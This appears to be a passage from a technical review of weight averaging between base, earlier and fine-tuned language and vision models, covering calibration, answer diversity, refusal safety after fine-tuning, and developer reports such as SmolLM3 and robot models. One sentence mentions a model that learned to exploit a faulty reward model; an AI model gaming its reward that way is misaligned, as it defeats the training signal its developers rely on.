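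### Confidence without accuracy

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, covers eight open models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The earlier model (α = 0) is the base model, and the later one (α = 1) is the developer's released instruction-tuned version, which has been through SFT and any further training. The two are therefore further apart than an SFT model and its RLHF version.

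A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin B by its number of answers |B|:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy in B − mean confidence in B|.

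Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them (70%) right, a gap of 0.20. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence and gets 18 (45%) right, a gap of 0.05. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-12B from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.02 to 0.53. If the tuned model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and ECE, or about 93%. Hu and colleagues measured a similar effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

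Calibration got worse in all eight models, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports worse calibration for six models, with a smaller average rise in ECE of 0.13. Using the chat format, which marks who is speaking, raised ECE by almost 0.03 more.

### Better exam answers, worse obedience

These are the results of plain linear averaging for Gemma-3-12B. The mathematics problems come from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

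| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | 42.4 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
| MMLU-Pro ECE | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Hard mathematics (%) | 16.3 | 26.2 | 39.1 | 43.3 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| IFEval (%) | 19.4 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 75.1 | 77.1 |

The equal-weight average of the two models was more accurate than either on MMLU-Pro and had half the tuned model's calibration error. The accuracy gain is more surprising, since the average's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27 is roughly midway between those of the two models.

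Hu and colleagues use spherical interpolation for their main results, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. For this model, the two methods' MMLU-Pro accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points at every α they tried. This is likely because the base and tuned weights, unlike the task vectors that WARP combined, point in nearly the same direction, so the arc and the line almost coincide.

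On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the even average scored 31 points below the tuned model and slightly below the 48.2% expected from picking one of the two endpoint models at random. In the ImageNet experiments, no average scored below its equivalent random-choice baseline. The paper's claim of a "Pareto-superior" frontier, meaning better on one measure without being worse on another, therefore applies to accuracy and calibration on particular benchmarks, not to the model's abilities as a whole.

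For a Gemma-3-12B assistant, α = 0.9 looks like a better choice than 0.5. It raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered ECE by 0.10, while IFEval fell by 2 points and mathematics scores did not drop. The same setting would be a bad choice for Llama-3.1-8B. With spherical interpolation at α = 0.9, that model's IFEval score dropped from 73.0% to 39.2%, although its ECE on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 0.20 to 0.07 and its accuracy rose slightly.

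If calibration is the only concern, temperature scaling is simpler than averaging. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change the top answer, so it cannot improve accuracy. Setting the constant requires labelled examples. Averaging can also help with open-ended tasks. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a group of people, the best averaged model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned model.

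### Does the gain grow with size?

Hu and colleagues report that averaging helps larger models more, with gains of over 4 points on MMLU-Pro for Gemma-3-12B and 27B. These gains are relative to the tuned model, which was the weaker endpoint on MMLU-Pro at both sizes. They also find that the best α settles near 0.4 to 0.5 on tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA as models grow. They describe the trends with size as broadly consistent in the Qwen2.5 family. The next table adds the gain over the better endpoint and the other model families. It uses linear averaging except for Llama, where the figures are for spherical interpolation because the paper gives no linear results.

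| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Base | Tuned | Best average | Best α | Gain over tuned | Gain over better endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 44.2 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 29.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 37.7 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
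| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 45.8 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemma's gain over its better endpoint grew with size, but more slowly than its gain over the tuned model. In the Qwen family, the 3B model gained the most. Llama gained nothing on this test, although it improved on GPQA.

The best α also varies more than Hu and colleagues suggest. On MMLU-Pro, it was between 0.7 and 0.9 for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. On GPQA, it differed even within the Gemma family, at 0.2 for the 12B model and 0.7 for the 27B. These best values come from the test results, so someone choosing α in advance should expect a slightly smaller gain. The benefit of size was steadier in the patching experiments, where larger CLIP models consistently forgot less.

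Extrapolating past the tuned model (α > 1) made performance worse. For Gemma-3-12B, α = 1.5 lowered the IFEval score to 58.8% and the mathematics score to 33.9%, and at α = 2 the model could do almost no hard mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had more success with values up to 1.5, but they started from the SFT model and so extended only the last stage of training. Extrapolating from the base model with the same α amplifies all the changes made in post-training.

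### Teaching a model to judge its own answers

In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared averaging with a method that builds calibration into training. Their baseline, STaR, has a model write solutions to mathematics problems and then trains it on the ones that reached the right answer. EPICAR also trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether its own solution is correct, using the wrong solutions that STaR discards as well as the right ones.

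They averaged each STaR model with its base model and reported results for the best of several values of α. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH in percent, then expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Base | STaR | STaR, then averaging | EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 / 0.38 | 7.4 / 0.38 | 7.6 / 0.38 | 8.6 / 0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 / 0.50 | 13.5 / 0.49 | 13.7 / 0.49 | 14.4 / 0.42 |
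| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 / 0.10 | 38.2 / 0.12 | 42.0 / 0.11 | 42.3 / 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 / 0.09 | 43.2 / 0.27 | 42.6 / 0.24 | 43.5 / 0.14 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 / 0.20 | 49.5 / 0.18 | 48.1 / 0.19 | 49.8 / 0.13 |

EPICAR had lower calibration error than averaging in four of the six models tested. The exceptions were the two smallest, Qwen-3-1.7B and Llama-3-1B, where training made calibration worse. EPICAR was also more accurate than averaging in every model except Llama-3-1B.

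This is a weak test of Hu and colleagues' method, because the endpoints are so different. STaR barely changed the Llama models, which were already badly calibrated, so averaging had almost no lost calibration to restore. Yeom and colleagues also measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was right, whereas Hu and colleagues used the probabilities of multiple-choice options. Qwen-3-4B is the most informative case, since STaR had tripled its calibration error. Moving it back towards the base model traded accuracy for calibration. At α = 0.2, the ECE was 0.10, close to the base model's, but accuracy was 1.4 points lower than STaR's. No average beat STaR on accuracy.

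The two approaches can work together. Averaging the EPICAR version of Llama-3-8B with its base model raised accuracy from 14.4% to 15.0%, though ECE also rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44.

### Many attempts at one problem

Overconfidence has a second cost when a model can try a problem several times. Mathematics and programming often allow this, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability ρ, then

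Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ.

With ρ = 0.2, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but eight attempts give 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

Two models with the same average Pass@1 on a set of problems can differ in Pass@k. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have an average Pass@1 of 50%, but with four attempts per problem, the first stays at 50% and the second reaches 94%.

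Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that SFT pushes models towards the first pattern. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked solutions to rephrased mathematics problems for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept improving, but Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked early. To see why, the researchers drew 100 solutions to each test problem. As training went on, the solutions contained fewer different answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic steps, as the model settled on one line of reasoning per problem, whether or not it was correct.

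They then averaged the checkpoint from the end of the first pass with later ones in equal proportion. This recovered almost all of the lost Pass@k and improved Pass@1. With averaging, both measures kept rising as the later checkpoint received more training. For some values of α, the average had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one.

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the correct solution, which is not always true. Dang and colleagues therefore also used a majority vote or a reward model to choose among the attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the averaged version of Gemma scored 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

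A test with a larger model supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of mathematics, science and programming solutions, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Pass@k never fell in this case, but it grew more slowly after the third pass through the training data. Averaging the third and last checkpoints improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k, though the competition has only 30 problems.

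### Uneven success

Dang and colleagues explain the loss with an upper bound on the average Pass@k:

average Pass@k ≤ 1 − (bias² + variance)^(k/2).

Bias is the average error rate, 1 − ρ, and variance is how much ρ differs between problems. In Ramé and colleagues' formula, variance meant differences between training runs. Both models in the two-problem example have a bias of 0.5. The model that always solves one problem and never the other has a variance of 0.25, so its Pass@4 cannot exceed 75%. The other model has zero variance and a bound of 94%. The bound can be loose, since the first model's true Pass@4 is only 50%, but it shows how uneven success limits the value of extra attempts.

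Longer SFT reduced the bias and increased the variance. Sampling at a higher temperature, the usual way to get more varied answers, makes the model pick unlikely words more often. This reduced the variance but raised the bias, because many of those words were wrong. Averaging the weights lowered both, and the last checkpoint had a lower Pass@k than the averaged model at every temperature tested.

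Variety also matters for reinforcement learning, because a model can only learn from correct solutions if it sometimes produces them. Dang and colleagues continued training with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards correct answers. Starting from the averaged model gave a higher Pass@1 with less data than starting from the last SFT checkpoint. It also beat starting from the early checkpoint with the best Pass@4.

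They support this with a proof for a much simpler problem, choosing among several equally good actions and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, both GRPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, eventually choose the same good action every time, because whichever good action is rewarded first becomes more likely and so gets rewarded more often. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE keeps the initial proportions among the good actions but cannot make them more even, so any variety has to be there before reinforcement learning starts.

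Starting from averaged weights helped less in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where the later model had learned to exploit a faulty reward model. Dang and colleagues averaged two checkpoints trained on worked solutions, and they rewarded only correct answers.

Newer work still finds a loss of variety. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning methods raise Pass@1 on two mathematics benchmarks but leave Pass@k below that of the base model when k is large. Averaging can help here too. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that averaging only blocks 20 to 28 of the checkpoints from steps 50 and 275 of a PPO run widened the range of solutions on 100 problems, while the observed Pass@1 rose from 0.278 to 0.305. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes a smooth trade-off between Pass@1 and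 Pass@100 when interpolating between a programming model trained for Pass@1 and one trained for Pass@8. Extrapolating to α = −0.5 or 1.5 made both measures worse.

### Why the early checkpoint is not the base model

Dang and colleagues call their method a variant of WiSE-FT, but the earlier of the two models they average has already trained on the target task. After one pass through the data, that model can write a solution in the expected form and often gets it right. A base model may do neither reliably, so averaging with it could lower Pass@1, much as averaging with a base model lowered instruction-following in Hu and colleagues' experiments. In Singh and colleagues' vision tests on Camelyon, averaging likewise helped only when the earlier model already had a classifier fitted to the task.

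The choice also limits what the experiment can show. Averaging restores variety that the model lost between its first and last passes through the mathematics data, but the results don't show whether it can restore abilities from pre-training that the first pass had already damaged. The method is also harder to use in practice because developers often release the base and final models but not the checkpoints in between.

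In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) recovered variety by copying the base model's weights into one continuous block of the tuned model's layers and leaving the rest unchanged. To choose the block, they used requests such as picking a random whole number from 0 to 5. A good model should answer with a permitted number and spread its choices evenly. They took the block that gave the most even spread while keeping at least 90% of the tuned model's probability of a valid answer. On creative writing, open-ended questions and mathematics, the resulting models gave more varied answers with little loss of quality.

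For comparison, they also tuned whole-model averages on the random-choice task, selecting α = 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Gemma-2-9B. Such small shares of the tuned model were probably enough because naming a single digit is a very easy instruction to follow. In Hu and colleagues' work, the related Gemma-3-12B lost nearly all of its instruction-following on IFEval at α = 0.1.

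### Averaging towards an unsafe model

A base model has not learned to refuse harmful requests, so averaging its weights with a tuned model's to restore calibration might also make the result more likely to answer them. Hu and colleagues checked for this with two tests. ToxiGen tests for toxic language about minority groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, so a lower score is safer.

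| α | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

A 10% share of base weights lowered the ToxiGen score by 28 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. For Gemma, the same α barely lowered scores on IFEval and mathematics. The ToxiGen drop is so abrupt that the test needs repeating, since a difference in how the tuned and averaged models received the questions could produce a similar jump. If the drop is real, it can't be predicted from the gradual declines on other benchmarks.

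Hazardous knowledge changed much less. The averaged Gemma models scored up to 2.6 points higher than the base model on WMDP, and the averaged Qwen models scored up to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen. These results don't quite support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that no averaged model is less safe than the base model, which is public anyway. The WMDP increase may be the same effect that improved MMLU-Pro, because both are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The tuned model is also a more relevant comparison for someone replacing a tuned assistant with an averaged one, and the averaged models score much lower than the tuned model on ToxiGen.

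### Averaging towards a safe model

In other cases, the earlier model is the safer one. Companies often take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on their own data, which can weaken the refusals even if the data are harmless. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%.

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA on four kinds of harmless data, then averaged each fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. Here α = 0 is the aligned model and α = 1 is the fine-tuned one. They then gave the models harmful instructions and used a separate classifier to count the harmful responses.

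The table shows results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the task score, then the percentage of harmful responses to the 330 instructions in a set called HEx-PHI. The medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers, from 0 to 100.

| Task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 / 1.2 | 67.8 / 12.4 | 69.2 / 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 52.4 / 1.2 | 57.1 / 38.9 | 57.4 / 4.1 |
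| Programming | 71.6 / 1.2 | 74.2 / 11.7 | 75.3 / 4.3 |
| Tool use | 89.8 / 1.2 | 89.9 / 3.5 | 92.7 / 2.4 |

Averaging removed much of the added harm and improved the task score in all four cases. Across all three models, it beat the fine-tuned model's task score in 9 of 12 cases and reduced harmful responses on HEx-PHI in 10. The two exceptions were tool-use models, where fine-tuning had done little or no damage to safety. Averaging also restored most of the instruction-following that LLaMA-3 had lost. Model size did not predict the damage to safety, since smaller Qwen models lost more than larger ones, while the larger Gemma model lost more than the smaller one.

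Farn and colleagues chose α by the task score on held-out data, which requires no safety data but can select an unsafe model. When they repeated the medical experiment with spherical interpolation, the chosen model had a slightly better task score of 57.9, but 24.3% of its responses were harmful, compared with 4.1% for linear averaging. This is most likely because selecting by task score led to a larger α, since the spherical and linear paths between two such similar models should be close. Checking responses to even a small set of harmful requests while choosing α would catch this problem.

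Averaging an aligned model with a version fine-tuned from it is closer to the vision experiments than averaging with a base model is. The aligned model already has the behaviour that needs protecting, just as zero-shot CLIP could already classify sketches, and it can usually attempt the new task. The fine-tuning is short and teaches from example answers, so the main problem with the later model is that it has become too narrow. A base model has no learned refusals or instruction-following to restore, and averaging with it shrinks the changes that produce most of the instruction-tuned model's useful behaviour. Refusing harmful requests is still a separate skill from giving medical advice, so the patching experiments, which used unrelated tasks, are a closer match than the ImageNet ones.

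The safety tests used only direct requests, not jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. A lower rate of harmful responses also does not show whether a model refuses harmless requests. Averaging is hard to rank against newer repairs, too. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than thirty methods for restoring safety after fine-tuning and finds that researchers typically test each one on their own damaged model with their own judge.

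## What released models and applied systems report

Researchers ran most of the experiments above to study averaging itself. Developers also average weights to repair a model they want to release, and they usually publish less than researchers do about the alternatives they tried.

### SmolLM3 and long texts

SmolLM3 is a language model with three billion parameters from Hugging Face, a company that develops and hosts open models. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes its training in five steps:

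1. Pre-training on about 11 trillion tokens.
2. Long-context training on 100 billion tokens, which raised the length of the training texts from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.
3. Reasoning training on 140 billion tokens, mostly worked solutions.
4. SFT on about 8 billion tokens.
5. Preference training with anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO.

After the last step, the model was better at mathematics, science, programming and chat, but worse on the RULER benchmark, which tests whether a model can find and use information in very long texts. Hugging Face traced the loss to the reasoning training two steps earlier, so it is not purely an alignment tax. The preference data may have added to the loss, because they contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens.

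Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that adding reasoning training before SFT nearly tripled the model's scores on a mathematics competition and a programming benchmark when it could reason at length.

Hugging Face combined the APO checkpoints into a model soup, then averaged the soup with a mid-training checkpoint that was good at long texts, giving the soup a weight of α = 0.9. The merged model, released as SmolLM3, recovered the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

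Hugging Face apparently found the ratio by trial, since the announcement says 0.9 and 0.1 gave the best performance. Its text doesn't list the other ratios, or the RULER scores before and after merging. Full recovery from a 10% share is surprising, because under the parabola used earlier to illustrate averaging, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.9 recovers only 19% of a lost ability. Perhaps the loss was small, the soup had already repaired part of it, or long-text ability returns faster than the parabola suggests.

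It is also unclear which model supplied the other 10%. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* lists a release called "LC expert", presumably short for long context. In the public discussion *short sft config*, the user zhengwenzhen describes this model as a separate branch that received a short round of SFT after long-context training. Another user read the announcement differently, and Hugging Face's reply in the thread does not resolve the disagreement. A separate branch would make sense, because a checkpoint from after the reasoning training would already have the suspected damage. In that case, the two models are closely related, but the second is not an earlier version of the first. Hugging Face released the checkpoints, so anyone can test other ratios.

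### Averaging compared with more training

Long-context training can also repair this kind of loss, even without weight averaging. In *PRISM* (2026), a model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens was 6.5 after mid-training on shorter texts. A further 1,000 steps of training on long texts raised it to 38.4, or to 42.2 when the researchers first averaged the mid-trained model with the base model at α = 0.85.

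*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, using a much larger model. A team at Thomson Reuters adapted open Qwen models, the largest with 397 billion parameters, to legal, tax and news work. The earlier model (α = 0) was already a finished assistant. The later one (α = 1) had trained on up to 200 billion more tokens, split roughly equally among company documents, synthetic text based on them, and general text meant to prevent forgetting. Despite the general text, the later model lost much of what it had learned in its original post-training.

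The team first tried to limit the loss of general ability with LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training. Each method preserved more of that ability, but the model learned less about the new domains. After the usual post-training, none of these models was better than one that had skipped the extra training, either in general ability or in knowledge of the new domains.

Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of tokens, averaged each model with the earlier checkpoint using values of α from 0.1 to 1, and gave every model the same amount of post-training. The best results came from training hard and then using a small α. These models beat the more cautiously trained ones on both the new domains and general ability. On ImageNet and in WARP, training fully and then averaging had also worked better than stopping early.

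This is unusually good evidence for a report on a released model, because it compares averaging with other ways to prevent forgetting. But the forgetting came from learning new subjects, so the comparison doesn't show that averaging works as well after preference training. The finished models also went through DPO and reinforcement learning, so their scores don't isolate the effect of averaging. The smaller Thomson model scored higher than the Qwen model it came from on legal tasks (75.2% vs. 72.7%) and general tasks (71.7% vs. 71.1%), but lower on coding (37.4% vs. 39.8%).

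Averaging can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model for web research that, after SFT, got worse at understanding long texts and following complex instructions. Its developers merged it with the original model before starting reinforcement learning. They used DELLA, a relative of DARE that is more likely to drop small weight changes, but they turned the dropping off and multiplied the weight changes from SFT by 0.9. With only one fine-tuned model, this seems equivalent to ordinary averaging at α = 0.9.

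### Averaging siblings

Other developers average only models from the same stage of training, to combine skills or reduce noise and not to recover an earlier ability.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes training specialists for different tasks with reinforcement learning and merging them into one model. The merged model kept most of the specialists' gains, though it lost part of the gain on a banking task. It also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, although no specialist was trained for it.

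*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging to reduce noise. The developers averaged the last six pre-training checkpoints, which were only about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and gave the later ones more weight. They report that the average was consistently better than any of the six alone. Because these checkpoints are nearly identical, the result is weak evidence about averaging a model with its pre-alignment version. The SmolLM3 team used both kinds of averaging, first combining sibling models into a soup and then averaging the soup with the long-text model.

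### A search model for fashion

In vision, *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* applies WiSE-FT to finding clothes that match a written description. Siqiao Xue and Chunxue Xu fine-tuned SigLIP2, a newer CLIP-type model, on 400,000 pairs of product pictures and text, penalising changes in the picture vectors during training. They then averaged the fine-tuned weights with those of the original SigLIP2.

The table shows recall, the share of all matching pictures that appear in the first ten results. The first two rows use products from the same catalogue as the training data, and the other two use outside collections. Marqo-fashionSigLIP is a competing fashion model.

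| Recall (%) | SigLIP2 (α = 0) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) | Averaged (α = 0.4) | Marqo-fashionSigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same catalogue, long queries | 67.9 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Same catalogue, short queries | 66.0 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 67.5 |
| Fashion200k | 26.1 | 24.8 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| H&M | 12.0 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.4 |

(Fashion200k has about 36 matching pictures per query on average, so ten results cannot include most of them.)

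The averaged model beat both original models in every row. The largest gain was on short queries, where fine-tuning alone had brought no improvement. Most of the advantage over LoRA that Xue and Xu report also comes from averaging. Before averaging, full fine-tuning was about two points better than their best LoRA model on long queries and almost level with it on the outside collections.

They also tried a greedy soup of checkpoints from the training run. It had higher recall than the WiSE-FT model on the training catalogue but fell below the original SigLIP2 on Fashion200k, as one would expect from an average that leaves out the original model.

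Xue and Xu tried α values of 0 and 0.2 to 1, in steps of 0.1, on the evaluation benchmarks. They chose 0.4 because it gave the largest minimum lead over the competing models across the benchmarks. Choosing α on the evaluation benchmarks probably makes the final scores slightly too high. They argue that the risk is small because α is a single number and every value from 0.3 to 0.6 beat all the competitors.

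That is a reasonable defence of the large gains over the two original models. It is weaker for the 0.3-point lead over Marqo-fashionSigLIP on Fashion200k, where a small advantage from choosing α could matter. That lead also depends on new labels. Marqo-fashionSigLIP was 2.7 points ahead with the original labels, but Xue and Xu found many of those labels wrong or incomplete. They had the AI model that wrote their training queries regrade the matches. Regrading the other two benchmarks the same way did not change the order of the models.

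Researchers can easily avoid choosing α on the test data. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) describes merging an instruction-tuned language model with a version trained on a set of documents. Its researchers chose the merge on validation data, using accuracy on the documents as the main criterion and three general tests as safeguards. They used the test set only after making that choice.

### Robots that lose their language

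The clearest failure of plain averaging comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model is a model that answers questions about images, further trained on robot demonstrations until it can turn an image and an instruction into movements. During that training, it can lose most of its ability to describe images.

In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tried to restore that ability by merging each of two robot models, π0-FAST and π0.5, with PaliGemma, the three-billion-parameter model that both were built from. Here α = 0 is PaliGemma and α = 1 is the robot model. The table shows accuracy on questions about pictures and the average success rate on three sets of simulated robot tasks.

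| Model | Questions about pictures (%) | Robot tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 80.0 |
| Plain average, α = 0.5 | 21.7 | 0 |
| Plain average, α = 0.7 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Plain average, α = 0.9 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| π0-FAST, learned coefficients | 28.9 | 71.4 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 91.3 |
| π0.5, one learned coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 4.3 |
| π0.5, learned coefficients | 48.7 | 90.2 |

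No plain average was useful. At α = 0.9, the model lost most of its robot skill and still answered questions slightly worse than π0-FAST. In the patching experiments, by contrast, moving the weights slightly back from their fine-tuned values barely affected the new task. Averaging evidently moves the weights out of the region where robot control works.

Aissi and colleagues replaced the single α with many coefficients. Like MonoSoup, their method splits each layer's change in weights into directions by singular value decomposition. Each direction k has a strength σₖ and is described by two vectors, uₖ and vₖ. The merged layer is

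θ = θ₀ + Σ αₖ × σₖ × uₖvₖᵀ,

where each αₖ lies between 0 and 1. If every αₖ has the same value, this is ordinary averaging. The full method has about 380,000 coefficients. The researchers kept both original models fixed and trained only these coefficients, so that the merged model would describe pictures as PaliGemma did and move as the robot model did.

This recovered most of π0.5's ability to answer questions with almost no loss in robot control. It recovered less of that ability in π0-FAST, and robot control fell by about nine points. Learning one coefficient per layer was not enough, even with the same training objective, so the extra data alone cannot explain the full method's success.

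A further experiment suggests why plain averaging fails. The researchers kept only the strongest directions in each layer and learned coefficients for them. With 16 directions, the merged model described pictures about as well as it did with more, but it failed every robot task. Success reached 64% with 256 directions and passed 90% only with 1,024. Robot control seems to depend on many small changes to the weights, and a single α shrinks all of them.

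All of these tests took place in simulation, and the data for training the coefficients came from the same benchmark as the robot tasks. Aissi and colleagues tested plain averaging only with π0-FAST, so plain averaging might do better with π0.5. Their method also loses some of the appeal of averaging because it requires data and another round of training.

### Merges that developers drop

Crisostomi says that developers commonly merge a fine-tuned model with its base model to recover general skills, but that researchers have studied this less systematically than other uses of merging. The examples include language models fine-tuned on animal sounds and on robotics tasks. Developers' reports show that the method is practical, even for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They are a poor guide to how often it works, because developers who try averaging and then drop it have little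 reason to write about it.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) is a rare report of unsuccessful merges, though its developers averaged checkpoints from the end of pre-training rather than weights from before and after fine-tuning. They tested several combinations, some averaged equally and others favouring later checkpoints. Some merges slightly improved the German results, but none was better across the board than the single checkpoint the developers had already selected, so they kept it and published the failed attempts in an appendix.
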